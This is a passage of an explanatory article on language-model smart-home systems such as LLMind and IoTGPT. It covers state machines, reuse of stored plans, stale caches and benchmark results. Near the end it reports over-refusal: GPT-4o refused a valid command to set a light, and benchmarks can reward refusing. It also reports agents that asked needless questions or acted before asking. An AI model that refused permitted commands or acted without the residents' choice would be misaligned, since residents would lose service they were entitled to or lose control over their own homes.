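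3. Another small model writes the function call, using the relevant part of the device's programming guide.

Du and colleagues chose the small models, which have 0.6 billion parameters, to suit cheap devices. The model for extracting values got 54.77% of the 4,800 test cases right before training, and all of them after training on 43,200 examples that GPT-4 had written for imaginary devices. GPT-4 also scored 100%, but it had written the correct answers to the test, so its score mainly measures its consistency. The matching step chose the right function more than 90% of the time even when a device had 40 functions.

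### Timeouts and a queue with one place

When many programs work on one task, they can block each other. A coordinator might wait for a report from a lock that has lost power, while every other device waits for the coordinator. Du and colleagues use state machines to prevent this kind of deadlock.

The coordinator's machine repeatedly requests reports from all device agents and then enters a state called "wait for devices' reports". It leaves that state when all the reports have arrived or when a time limit expires, so a broken lock can't delay the heating indefinitely. It then interprets whatever reports it has and sends new subtasks if a person has asked for something. A separate part of the coordinator records new instructions in the meantime.

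Each device agent has a finite-state machine with states for preparing the device, waiting for the result of the function call and finishing the job. These states have time limits, and if one expires, the agent records the subtask as a failure. A timeout shows only that no result arrived in time. If a front door lock moves its bolt but its reply is lost, the agent records a failure even though the door is locked.

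New subtasks wait in a queue that holds only one. If another subtask arrives before the agent has started on the waiting one, the new subtask replaces it. This can be useful when the waiting command is outdated, such as when someone comes home and "unlock the front door" replaces "lock the front door". But if one controller operates two windows, "close the kitchen window" could replace "close the bedroom window", and the bedroom window would stay open unless the coordinator noticed that no result had come back and asked again.

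Du and colleagues call this a "best-effort" protocol. It doesn't guarantee that a device agent will carry out a subtask, and they say the result may be unsatisfactory even if it does. The time limits keep the software running when a device fails, but a system can keep polling on schedule for hours while the front door stays unlocked.

### The warehouse test

Du and colleagues compared the two versions of LLMind in a simulated warehouse with five shelves and one to ten mobile robots from different manufacturers. A manager asks the system to check the shelves for free space. The coordinator assigns shelves to robots, and each robot needs code to drive to a shelf, photograph it, analyse the image and report back. When there are more robots than shelves, the extra robots stay idle. The team ran the test 100 times for each number of robots.

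A run succeeded only if the scripts for all the robots were correct. With the first LLMind, the success rate fell as the number of robots rose from one to five, and writing the code took longer. Each additional robot had its own API, so the central model had to follow more instructions and had more chances to make a mistake. LLMind 2.0 stayed reliable however many robots there were, because each agent wrote code for only one robot. It was also faster, because the agents worked at the same time.

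LLMind 2.0 failed in 33 of 1,000 runs. In one it chose the wrong API function, in 23 it extracted the wrong values and in nine it wrote incorrect code. The model that extracted the values had made no mistakes on the GPT-4 examples. Du and colleagues think the functions of practical robots differed too much from those GPT-4 had invented for the training data. Larger models made fewer coding errors but took longer to respond.

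The test measured whether the generated code was correct. Du and colleagues excluded driving, shelf inspection and reporting from their timings, so the figures cover only the software's work before anything happens on the warehouse floor. A correct script can still send a robot to a shelf blocked by a pallet. Similarly, a correct command to close a window at home would pass the test even if a flowerpot were in the way.

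The comparison also doesn't show how much an FSM helps. LLMind 2.0 divides a request into subtasks as the first version does, but it moves the code-writing to the devices, uses different models for it and shows each model only a small part of a programming guide. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The result does support the broader idea that models write more reliable code when each coding job is small, which was also why the first LLMind used an FSM.

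### A microwave oven as a test of physical results

Two smaller demonstrations of LLMind 2.0 used real equipment and measured the outcome. In one, two devices shared a Wi-Fi connection, and each had to upload a picture within 16 seconds. The device with an experimental radio became too slow when the other joined. The coordinator inferred from the devices' reports that the other device had capacity to spare, so it changed the slow device's settings in several rounds to give it more transmission time. The slow device's upload time fell to 15.37 seconds, and the other device still met its target.

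In the other demonstration, the researchers switched on a microwave oven, which interfered with the Wi-Fi. The device with the experimental radio could provide details of the interference, and the coordinator used them to tell the second device to switch to another frequency band. The second device's packet loss fell to 6.7%, well below the 20% limit. The first device couldn't change bands without restarting, so it recovered only after the researchers turned the oven off.

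Both demonstrations used closed-loop control, and they come closer than the warehouse test to showing whether the connection works, which is what a resident cares about. But each is a single demonstration, and neither gives a failure rate. The microwave example also shows that coordination has limits, since the system identified the cause of the fault but couldn't help one of the two devices.

### Three uses of a state machine

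In the first LLMind, the language model writes its plan as a finite-state machine. It drafts a new one for each unfamiliar request and uses it as an outline for the code. Cui and colleagues describe no separate software that checks the script's commands against the machine while the script runs. If the model made a mistake converting the machine into Python, the script would simply do something different from the plan.

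LLMind 2.0 adds state machines as a protocol between programs. Engineers designed these machines in advance, and the same ones apply to warehouse robots and Wi-Fi equipment. They determine when the coordinator requests a report, how long an agent waits and what it records after a timeout. They contain no rule about when a door may lock or how warm a room should be.

An FSM can also limit which actions are permitted. The machine is then outside the model, and ordinary code accepts or rejects each of the model's choices. In *SHERPA* (2025), a framework for controlling language models, the model chooses its next step from the transitions available in the current state, and guards can narrow the choice further. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a study of industrial automation, has a model plan a route through a given state machine to recover from a fault. If the route contains an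 invalid transition, the system rejects it and prompts the model again. A home could likewise refuse an unlock command in the "Away" state unless a resident had entered a PIN.

A finite-state machine guarantees only what its rules cover. *UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that divides a request among several computers and phones. A state machine with four states (START, CONTINUE, FINISH and FAIL) governs the agent that writes the plan. The agent can change the plan during the work, but ordinary code enforces three invariants, conditions that must always hold: no task may run on two devices at once, tasks may not wait for each other in a circle, and the agent may not edit a task that has already started.

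Zhang and colleagues support these rules with a formal model and a proof sketch, but the system completed only 70.9% of 55 test tasks. The invariants concern the plan's structure, so a plan can satisfy them and still contain the wrong tasks. In the leaving-home example, code could guarantee that the door never locks before the windows close, but the resident could still return to a cold house because the model had set the heating to 6°C instead of the 16°C she wanted.

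### A plan that nobody has checked

A finite-state machine that a model has drafted for itself gives even less assurance, because nothing establishes that it describes the right process. LLMind could convert the leaving-home machine into Python without error, and the script would still lock the door while the resident was coming in, since the fault is in the plan.

To find the fault, someone has to write a separate specification of what must never happen. For this machine, it might be "the process never ends in 'Away' while someone is home". A program can then test all ten combinations of the five states and whether anyone is home, without operating the real lock. Starting from "Locking door" with nobody home, it tries the event "someone returns". The machine has no transition for this event, so a version that ignores unexpected events stays in "Locking door", now with someone home. The door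 then locks, the heating goes down and the machine reaches "Away" with the resident inside, which violates the specification.

LLMind has no such specification and no such test. Adding them would help only if the specification were written independently of the model's draft. If the same model wrote both from the same sentence, it might omit from both the possibility that people come back. The test would also rely on the devices' reports, which can be wrong. A lock with a badly fitted bolt may report "door locked" when the bolt hasn't reached the frame.

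A model might omit less if it drafts the machine event by event. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a single prompt with methods that build the machine in stages. In the event-driven method, the model goes through a list of events and works out which states the machine enters and leaves and what actions it performs for each one. If "someone returns" is on the list, the model has to consider it. But it may not be on the list, because the resident's original sentence doesn't mention it, and then the method can't help.

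Even without a specification, the FSM divides the coding into smaller steps and gives people a plan they can inspect. The table of states and events above takes less skill to read than a Python script, and its empty column under "Someone returns" is easy to notice, whereas a script doesn't show where code is missing. Inspection isn't a dependable safeguard, since people in the 2019 study of trigger-action rules had trouble predicting what most kinds of faulty rule would do. It also helps only if the system shows somebody the plan. In the check-in demonstration, the user receives an acknowledgement and then a report, but doesn't see the state machine. LLMind then saves scripts that have worked so that it can use them for later requests. A script that locks the door correctly on a day when nobody comes back can therefore enter the archive without the transition for someone returning.

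## What happens when the system reuses an earlier plan?

Households often ask for the same things, so LLMind runs a script from its experience archive when someone makes a request similar to an earlier one. This saves the time needed to write new code and gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. However, reusing a script also repeats any mistake in it and can apply an old plan to a home that has since changed.

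### LLMind's experience archive

The search takes four steps:

1. The model shortens the request to as few words as possible, because people add habits of speech that would make the comparison less accurate.
2. Software converts the short version into a vector.
3. The coordinator measures the distance between this vector and the vectors of earlier requests.
4. If it finds a match, it runs the stored script without any new planning. Otherwise the model writes a new script.

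Cui and colleagues don't state how close two vectors must be to count as a match. With a strict limit, the system would miss many requests that are worded differently and lose most of the time that reusing scripts saves, while a loose limit would sometimes lead it to run the wrong script. They also don't report how often the archive returned the right script.

Cui and colleagues describe the stored scripts as validated, but the validation covers only syntax errors and hardware problems. If a resident asks for a dark living room to watch a film, the script might also turn off the hall light while someone is on the stairs. If every device replies normally, LLMind stores the script, which turns off the hall light again on the next film night. Cui and colleagues describe no step in which a resident's complaint removes a script from the archive.

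A stored script is a program, so it can take new readings each time it runs. The script that counted the party guests would count whoever is in the room next time. But facts that the model wrote into the script don't change. If the script sends a robot to the kitchen corner for a Coke and the owner has since moved the refrigerator, the robot will still drive to the corner.

Shortening the request can also remove an important detail. "Turn off all the lights except the one in the nursery" might become "turn off lights", which would match a script that turns off every light in the home.

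### Sharing a home's internet connection

In LLMind's second demonstration, three people share a connection limited to 100 megabits per second (Mbps). The router can give each person 20, 30 or 50 Mbps. Eason is watching a film that lags slightly, and he asks for a faster connection. LLMind has no script for this, so the model writes one that raises his speed from 20 to 30 Mbps.

Eason then asks for another increase. His wording is different, but the coordinator finds the stored script and runs it. This time the script stops, because Ada already has 50 Mbps and a second increase would exceed the limit. LLMind reports the reason to Eason.

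Cui and colleagues don't give the third person's speed, x, but it must have been 20 Mbps if Ada had 50 Mbps throughout. The first increase was possible only if 30 + 50 + x ≤ 100, so x was at most 20, which is also the lowest level.

| | Eason | Ada | Third person | Total (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 20 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| After the first increase | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
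| If the second increase went ahead | 50 | 50 | 20 | 120 |

Reuse is safe here because the script reads everyone's current speed before it changes anything. A script that only stored "set Eason to the next level" would have broken the limit.

The limit doesn't determine who should get the faster connection. If Ada dropped to 30 Mbps, Eason could have 50 and the total would still be 100. Ada might agree if she were only reading the news, or refuse if she were in a video call with her doctor. The script has no rule for choosing between them, so Ada keeps her 50 Mbps because she had it first. LLMind's prompt also favours Eason, naming him as the "employer" and forbidding the model to assign tasks that don't come from the employer's instructions. Cui and colleagues give no equivalent rule for Ada or the third person.

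### IoTGPT's task memory

IoTGPT, the research system that prepares a bedroom for sleep, stores smaller pieces than LLMind does. Its three stages are Decompose (dividing a request into tasks), Derive (writing device commands with blanks) and Refine (filling in the blanks).

The task memory has a level for each stage. The top level holds requests, such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep". The middle level holds tasks, such as "adjust air conditioner temperature", and their commands, with blanks for the values. The bottom level holds the values for each context, such as cooling at 20°C for "sleeping". Several requests can share a task, so "keep the kitchen cool" can use the same air conditioner commands with a different temperature.

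IoTGPT compares a new request with stored ones by the cosine similarity of their vectors. If the request matches a stored one, IoTGPT can skip Decompose. If a task matches a stored task, IoTGPT can skip Derive for that task, and if the context also matches, it reuses the stored values.

IoTGPT stores preferences in terms of six properties of the home (temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security) rather than as device settings. From a record of past commands, the model might infer that the resident likes a low temperature when sleeping. If the air conditioner is later removed and only a fan is left, IoTGPT can set the fan's speed to suit that preference. But it doesn't take side effects into account. If a resident likes a room both cool and quiet, it turns on the air conditioner despite the noise.

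The resident reviews the proposal once, after the Refine step. They can use ordinary language to add a task, remove one or change a value, and IoTGPT stores the correction for next time. Unlike LLMind's archive, its memory can therefore contain plans that a person has had the chance to reject.

The review also makes the resident responsible for noticing dangerous commands, as *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* acknowledges. One participant in its user study complained that an agent had suddenly raised the television's volume to 100. The paper suggests that future versions limit such values automatically.

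### What the tests of IoTGPT measured

The developers gave IoTGPT the same 97 tasks as Sasha and SAGE, in a simulated home with 26 devices, and averaged the results of three runs. IoTGPT first did the tasks with an empty memory, which it filled as it worked. It then repeated them with the filled memory, after GPT-4o had reworded every request.

With an empty memory, IoTGPT completed up to 83.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. The paper claims a success rate up to 85% higher than that of the older systems, in relative terms. With GPT-4o, Sasha completed 49.5% of the tasks, and 1.85 times that is about 92%, which appears to be IoTGPT's result with a full memory. This is about 42 percentage points above Sasha's result, and the memory seems to account for only about eight of them.

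The headline reductions in delay (up to 78%) and cost (44%) also come from comparisons with the older systems. Filling the memory reduced IoTGPT's own delay by 34% and its cost by 25%.

The developers also tested a version that stored whole requests instead of dividing them into tasks. With a full memory, its success rate improved by only 1.4%, compared with 9.9% for the normal version, largely because reworded requests often failed to match the stored ones. LLMind's archive also works with whole requests, but it shortens them first, which may make matches easier to find.

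These results come from favourable conditions. Every reworded request had a stored counterpart with the same meaning, so the test shows whether IoTGPT recognises a familiar request, but not whether it rejects one that only looks familiar. The measure of success ignores personalised values, so a plan that sets the bedroom to 28°C for someone who likes 20°C can still pass. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of the plans made with an empty memory included commands that were not in the correct answer, such as locking the door in response to a request to save energy. The developers regard many of these as useful. The resident's review was switched off, so the results don't show how many errors people would have caught.

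The 15 participants in the user study, aged 24 to 32, first rated the systems' responses to eight vague requests in two homes with different devices. On a scale of one to seven, they gave IoTGPT 6.0 for matching settings to preferences, SAGE 3.0 and Sasha 2.2. When the devices changed, IoTGPT still scored 5.6. But participants judged the systems against preferences that IoTGPT had extracted from 100 past commands invented by GPT-4o, not against their own preferences. The ratings show that IoTGPT can follow a written profile, which is easier than learning what a person likes.

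The participants then used IoTGPT, SAGE and the SmartThings app to set up three standing rules. IoTGPT produced correct commands every time, and a full memory shortened the wait by 69% to 76%. With an empty memory, IoTGPT was not significantly faster than the app on the rule of medium difficulty. Each session lasted 60 to 80 minutes, which is too short to show how well reused plans work after someone moves house, buys a new heater or starts to prefer a different temperature.

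### Similar words with opposite meanings

"Lock the front door" and "unlock the front door" concern the same door and differ by one word. A system that compares requests as vectors may therefore place them close together, but running the wrong script would leave the home unlocked or lock someone out.

Tests on other sentences suggest that this is a real weakness. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested models that convert text into vectors. One example compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94, and none of the nine models in the example scored the paraphrase higher than the negation.

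Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated almost identical in meaning, the models placed the two sentences closer together than a sentence and its negation in only 77% of cases. For pairs rated slightly less similar, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Cao didn't test the model that IoTGPT uses, and the sentences weren't household commands, so these figures aren't an error rate for door-lock commands.

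Two smaller results agree. In an example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless words added and 0.98 to its negation. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that sentence pairs with a negation or an antonym scored higher on average than pairs experts had rated highly similar, but its sample was too small for a statistical test.

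A stricter similarity limit doesn't stop the system from reusing the wrong plan. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.91 between "check email" and "send email", but only 0.65 between two requests with the same meaning. Any limit low enough to accept the second pair also accepts the first. Basu also tested this kind of matching on requests to assistants and smart homes. At a limit of 0.70, the system found a match for 16.9% of requests, and 83.1% of those matches were correct. At 0.85, it found a match for only 5.6% of requests, and 84.8% of those matches were correct. The exact figures are uncertain because only Basu labelled the requests, but about one match in six was wrong at either limit.

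Similarity reflects a request's topic better than the details that make a command right or wrong. *SemanticALLI* (2026) makes this point about stored answers in general. A better method is to extract the important parts of a request and compare them exactly. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) matches keywords in this way and reports fewer false and missed matches. Basu's system extracts the action and its target, and keeps details such as names separate. It would compare "lock, front door" with "unlock, front door" and find two different actions.

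Extraction can fail too. Basu's method put 91% of requests in the right class when there were eight classes, but only 55% when there were 20 broader ones. For a lock, a simpler check would be ordinary code that reads the stored script before it runs and refuses it if the request contains "lock" and the script sends an unlock command. Neither LLMind nor IoTGPT describes such a check. A resident using IoTGPT could notice the wrong command during the review, but LLMind runs the matching script immediately.

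### A home that has changed

A stored plan can also become wrong while the request stays the same. Suppose the plan for "we're leaving" turns down the heating and locks the door. It works well for a year, until a new flatmate moves in who works from home some days. On those days the plan leaves him in a cold flat, although every device still carries out its commands and the plan runs without reporting an error.

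*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure outside the home, in models that answered questions and wrote code. It calls a stored result "stale" once a change in the facts has made it fail more often. Many systems decide whether to keep a stored result by adding a point for each success and subtracting one for each failure. If the leaving-home script now fails one time in four, it still gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points per use on average, so its score keeps rising.

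Zhou and colleagues propose giving failures more weight. If q₀ is the failure rate before the change and q₁ the rate after it, a failure should count ln(q₁/q₀) against the script, and a success should count ln((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)) in its favour. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, these weights are about 1.61 and 0.24, so one failure should cancel roughly seven successes. Counting each failure as 7 and each success as 1, the evidence against the script falls by an average of 0.6 per use before the change (0.05 × 7 − 0.95 = −0.6) and rises by an average of 1 per use after it (0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = +1). The system drops the script when the evidence against it reaches a set limit.

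In tests, two common counting methods left about half of 156 stale results in use at the end, compared with 2% for the weighted method. In one case, an edit to the facts reduced a stored result's accuracy from 100% to 37%. The weighted method detected the change after four checked answers, while the counting methods never dropped the result and served 2,427 wrong answers.

But this method works only if the system can tell whether each use succeeded, and in a home perhaps only the residents can tell. A reply from the thermostat shows that it accepted the temperature, not that the flatmate wanted it. LLMind records which scripts ran without error, so it would count a script as a success even if it left the flatmate cold. A system could ask for a rating, or treat a quick manual correction as a failure, such as when somebody turns the heating back up within ten minutes. Both signals would miss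 some failures, because some people who are cold will put on a jumper without giving a rating or changing the heating.

Rare requests are harder still, because it takes longer to collect enough checked uses to trust a stored result. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a system needs roughly ln(1/δ)/KL of them, where δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad result and KL measures how much one use reveals about whether the result is good. To distinguish a script that works 95% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk, KL is about 0.144 and the system needs about 21 checked uses. A nightly bedroom script would reach that number in three weeks, but a script for leaving on holiday, run twice a year, would take more than ten years, and the home would have changed long before then.

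The system should check for changes directly. The hub usually detects when someone adds, removes or renames a device, so it can mark the affected scripts for replanning. Zhou and colleagues recommend discarding stored results after a large announced change and using the weighted count to catch unannounced ones. The hub may have no record of a new flatmate, so the leaving-home script should also read the presence sensors each time it runs, just as the internet script reads the current speeds.

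IoTGPT implements part of this. When it reuses a stored request, it leaves out tasks for unavailable devices, notifies the resident and suggests alternatives. But when a new request matches a stored one, IoTGPT can skip the stage in which the model chooses devices, so the bedroom routine might never include a recently bought humidifier unless the resident adds it during the review.

### Somebody else's preference

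IoTGPT stores preferences by context, such as sleeping or exercising, and does not describe separate tables for different residents. If one person likes to sleep at 20°C and his partner asks the system to get the bedroom ready for sleep, it may match the request and context correctly but retrieve his preferred temperature instead of hers.

Reusing an earlier plan becomes more likely as people get used to a system and say less. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,780 simulated dialogues, some of them in households of three people with different preferences. In each dialogue, a command loses detail in four steps. It may start by giving the room, the device and a temperature of 26 degrees, and end as a request to "take care of" the air conditioner tonight. By then the temperature is only in the record of earlier conversations, and the system has to know whose conversations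 to search. None of the ten language models tested could reliably carry out the shortest commands. Even with tools to search the earlier dialogues, they were less accurate than with complete commands.

*Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a model recalls the correct preference but still produces the wrong device command. The team at Midea, the appliance maker behind AirAgent, built a test from real users' records. It checks whether a model stores, deletes, uses or ignores a preference when it should. For example, a resident who asks for a warmer bedroom because she has a cold tonight may not want the system to remember that temperature. In a month-long trial with real users, training models on these distinctions raised the share of tasks Midea's assistant completed by 1.34%.

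To avoid mixing up people's preferences, a system should store each one with its owner's name and use it only after identifying the speaker. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the system needs an explicit rule for conflicts. Without one, a model may favour whoever sounds more assertive or speaks more often.

Such a rule can be clear but unfair. *MAP* (2025) includes a care-robot scenario in which conflicts are settled by the alphabetical order of the residents' first names. Applied to the internet connection, this rule would give Ada priority over Eason in every dispute, even when she is asleep and her phone is downloading updates. But the residents could at least read and replace the rule, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a model's output.

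### An approval that no longer fits

A resident approves a plan in a particular situation. Suppose she asks IoTGPT to cool the bedroom on a July night, and it proposes a plan that includes opening a motorised window on the ground floor. She approves the plan in the review, and the system stores it. In September, while she is away, a house-sitter makes the same request. The request matches the stored plan and the window works, but she approved opening it on a night when she was at home.

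If the house-sitter is asked to review the plan again, he can remove the window from it, provided he realises that the window is a risk. He can't do this with a standing rule, because IoTGPT's user reviews the rule when installing it, and it then runs whenever its conditions are met. The user has given a standing approval, which is consent given once that covers later actions. LLMind runs scripts without showing them to anybody, so it has no approval to store.

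An expiry date would limit how long a stored approval lasts. The summer plan could end on 31 August, after which the system would need a new one. *Local-Splitter* (2026) uses this method for programming assistants that reuse answers about a company's code. Its stored answers have a configurable lifetime and belong to a single workspace, and users can mark a request as sensitive so that the system doesn't store the answer. A home system could similarly keep separate memories for each resident and never reuse a stored plan that unlocks a door.

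A date alone wouldn't have helped if the owner had gone away in July. The system would have to store the conditions of the approval too, such as "only while I am at home", and check them before opening the window. It would also need to record who gave the approval, so that a house-sitter's approval doesn't replace the owner's.

The two published home systems implement only some of these remedies:

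| What goes wrong | Remedy | LLMind | IoTGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar request has the opposite meaning | Compare the action and device exactly | None described | None described, but the resident can notice the error in the review |
| The home has changed | Check current conditions before reuse | Checks in individual scripts, such as the one for internet speed | Leaves out unavailable devices |
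| The preference belongs to someone else | Store the person with the preference | The internet script is for Eason, but there is no general rule | Separates preferences by context only |
| An old approval no longer fits | Store who approved, the conditions and an expiry date | None described | Updates preferences and stores corrections, but sets no expiry date |

The hub could keep the missing records without a better language model. It could store a name, a date and a list of conditions beside each script, and ordinary code could quickly compare them with the present situation. Filling in the records correctly is the difficult part, because the person who approved the window script would have to think of the nights when she is away, or the system would have to prompt her about them.

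## How often do these systems do the right thing, and do they know when they have not?

A record of who approved a plan is useful only if the plan does what the household wanted. Researchers can measure how often that happens in three ways. They can compare the text of the model's commands with a correct answer, run the commands in a simulated home and inspect the devices afterwards, or check the state of a real device, such as whether a bolt has reached the door frame.

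### What the tests score

For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each and had GPT-3.5 write more than 170,000 instructions for them. A model passes if the text of its API calls matches the reference answer, such as the call that sets the master bedroom light to 50%.

*SMH-Bench* runs commands in a simulated home, carrying out valid ones and rejecting invalid ones, then compares the resulting device states with a target. Any sequence of commands that reaches the target passes, provided every other device stays as it was. If the request were only to dim the bedroom lamp, a plan that also turned off the kitchen light would fail. The 1,100 tasks include standing rules, questions about devices and requests that depend on earlier conversation.

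Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, who compared single calls with loops, also ran their agents in a live Home Assistant installation, but they based their published scores on comparisons of text. They then simulated power cuts in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026), using the real Home Assistant software with simulated devices. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested agents that schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger around electricity prices that change every half hour. They scored the agents' submitted schedules using archived prices and no physical appliances.

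| Test | What it scores | Is doing nothing ever right? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Text of the commands | Yes, if the device or function doesn't exist. The model must then return an error |
| *SMH-Bench* | Simulated device states, plus the text of answers and questions | Yes, if the device is missing or already in the right state, or if the model should ask first |
| Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, live installation | Text of the commands | Yes, for the impossible parts of a request |
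| Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, power cuts | Simulated device states | Not for a whole run, because each contains at least one fault, but some devices need no action |
| Jonah and colleagues | Submitted schedules | Yes, if no schedule can meet the conditions. The agent must then report this |

None of these tests measured how often a real device ended up in the right state.

### Results for commands, rules and repairs

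With four worked examples in the prompt, the best model in the test by Li and colleagues was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It correctly handled 84% of valid instructions for a single device, 58% of valid instructions involving several devices, and 38% of requests that mixed possible and impossible commands. GPT-4o scored 74%, 46% and 23% respectively.

*SMH-Bench* tested 13 newer models in two arrangements. In one, the model reads a full description of the home and answers once. In the other, it works as an agent, starting with a list of rooms and devices and looking up everything else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in both, completing 83.5% of tasks with a single answer and 85.2% as an agent.

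The average combines easy and hard tasks. As an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 94% of the simplest commands but only 64% of the tasks that required a standing rule. It completed 71% of the rule tasks when it responded in a single answer, and no other model scored higher on them in either arrangement. Unlike a command, a rule needs the correct trigger as well as the correct actions. In one failed task, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever sensors detected a person. The agent inspected the sensors, asked the user to confirm which were available and never created the rule.

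Larger homes also caused more failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average as an agent fell from 90% in small flats to 79% in a home with 135 devices. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on requests that combined several operations fell from 81% to 14%. An agent in a large home has to search more devices and look up more information before it acts. One user asked for a reception room to feel welcoming for guests, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. The agent was limited to ten tool calls and used most of them to inspect the lights. It had adjusted only one light when it reached the limit.

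Many agents found the right device but sent an incomplete command. One tried to start a water heater without giving the required temperature and quantity of water, so the simulator rejected the command. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the agent, missing values like these made up about 40% of the errors the researchers classified.

The power-cut experiment tested a longer job. Before the outage, the agent could charge the electric car, whose battery would supply the home. During the outage it had to ration that power, and afterwards it had to return every device to its earlier state. The simulated devices randomly resumed normally, came back off or with the wrong settings, or stayed unavailable. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez ran nine models with two prompts, three lengths of warning and 15 sets of random device conditions, for 810 runs in total.

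With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired 96% of the faults and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that can run on a home computer, repaired 94%. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, repaired 20%. The team then used software to rewrite the prompt. With the new prompt, Qwen3.8-27B left more charge in the car (28% on average, up from 20%) but met less of the critical demand during the outage (62%, down from 84%). Critical devices included heating and machines that help people breathe at night. The share of faults repaired afterwards stayed at 94%, so reporting only that number would have hidden the change.

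### A live installation without critical devices

Home Assistant provides a restricted interface that lets a language model send only standard requests, and only to devices that the owner has made available. In the earlier study, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected this interface as too limited because it excludes all administrative tasks, and they wanted the agents to have more autonomy. They wrote their own tools for Home Assistant's REST API, the general interface that other programs use to manage its devices and automations. These tools gave the agents access similar to that of a privileged user.

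The researchers required the agents to use a temporary access token that a person could revoke at any time, and gave them no tools for reaching the operating system or the network settings. When the researchers asked for information from those areas, the agents tried to get it with the tools they had and failed. The installation combined dummy devices with real ones, such as a smart light, but the researchers left out all critical devices to keep the risk low.

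In this installation the agents turned lights on and off, reported the weather and wrote working automations. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez don't report how many commands they tried or how many failed, so the live part of their work shows that the connection works but not how often commands succeed. An agent with wide access can do more damage than one behind the restricted interface. The live part is weak evidence about how such an agent would handle a lock or a heater, because this home contained little that it could damage.

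The study's measurements used 250 of the mixed instructions from Li and colleagues. The best F1 score was 89.9%, but F1 gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the model's commands that are correct, recall R is the share of the required commands that the model produced, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a request needs four commands and the model writes five, of which three are correct. Then P = 0.6, R = 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67, although the request as a whole has failed.

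The evidence that loops help with failures is weak. It comes from only 25 questions, no model scored above 49% on them, and the margins of error for loops and single calls overlap in every case.

### What a success rate means at home

If each action succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n actions succeed with probability pⁿ. At 97% per action, a bedtime routine with five actions fully succeeds about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). LLMind 2.0 failed in 33 of 1,000 warehouse runs, a success rate of 96.7% per run.

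The results from Li and colleagues allow a rough check of this formula. Their mixed instructions involved 6.2 devices on average, and o3-mini's F1 score on them was 0.856. If we treat that score as the chance of getting one command right, the formula predicts that 0.856^6.2, or 38%, of the requests should succeed completely, which matches the measured figure. For GPT-4o, the predicted and measured figures were both 23%. DeepSeek-R1 completed 28% of requests, compared with a predicted 21%, probably because its errors clustered in fewer requests. By the same estimate, the 89.9% in the later study would mean complete success on only about half of the requests.

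A household that gives N commands a day, each with probability p of success, should expect N(1 − p) errors a day. With 20 commands a day and a 99% success rate, that is about one error every five days. The same household would have about one error a day at the 94.6% that Xiaomi reports for MiCU on requests from its own users. It would need a success rate of about 99.986% to have only one error a year.

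If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *SMH-Bench* has 150 tasks that each involve one simple command, so a model that completed all of them could still have an error rate of 2%. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, that is two errors every five days. Showing that a system makes no more than one error a year in this household would take about 22,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the commands that people give at home.

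If a system carries out 99% of commands correctly, a front door that someone locks every night would stay unlocked three or four times a year. An average over all commands doesn't show whether the errors affect locks or lamps, so a useful test would report error rates for locks, heaters and ovens separately.

### When the right answer is to do nothing

In one instruction from Li and colleagues, the user asks to switch the storage room's air purifier to strong mode. The room has no air purifier, so the right answer is an error message. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B failed every single-device instruction of this kind, while GPT-4o got 79% right. GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake, refusing a valid command to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off.

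A test that rewards refusal can favour a system that refuses too often. Impossible instructions for a single device made up 39% of the test, so a program that answered every request with an error message would have scored at least 39% overall. Without worked examples, ten of the 13 models scored lower than that. The researchers also tried giving a model descriptions of only the most relevant rooms, but the software that selected the rooms often chose the wrong ones. The model then carried out fewer valid instructions correctly but rejected more of the invalid ones, probably because it couldn't find the devices that the user had named.

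*SMH-Bench* adds cases in which the model should ask before acting. When models had to answer in one step, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked an unnecessary question in 60 tasks and acted when it should have asked in 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked unnecessarily in only 14 tasks but acted too soon in 46. Their average scores were close, at 81% and 77%, but in a home GPT-5.4 would annoy residents with questions more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would more often turn on something that nobody had chosen. Being able to look things up as an agent helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 handle 91% of ambiguous requests correctly, up from 61%.

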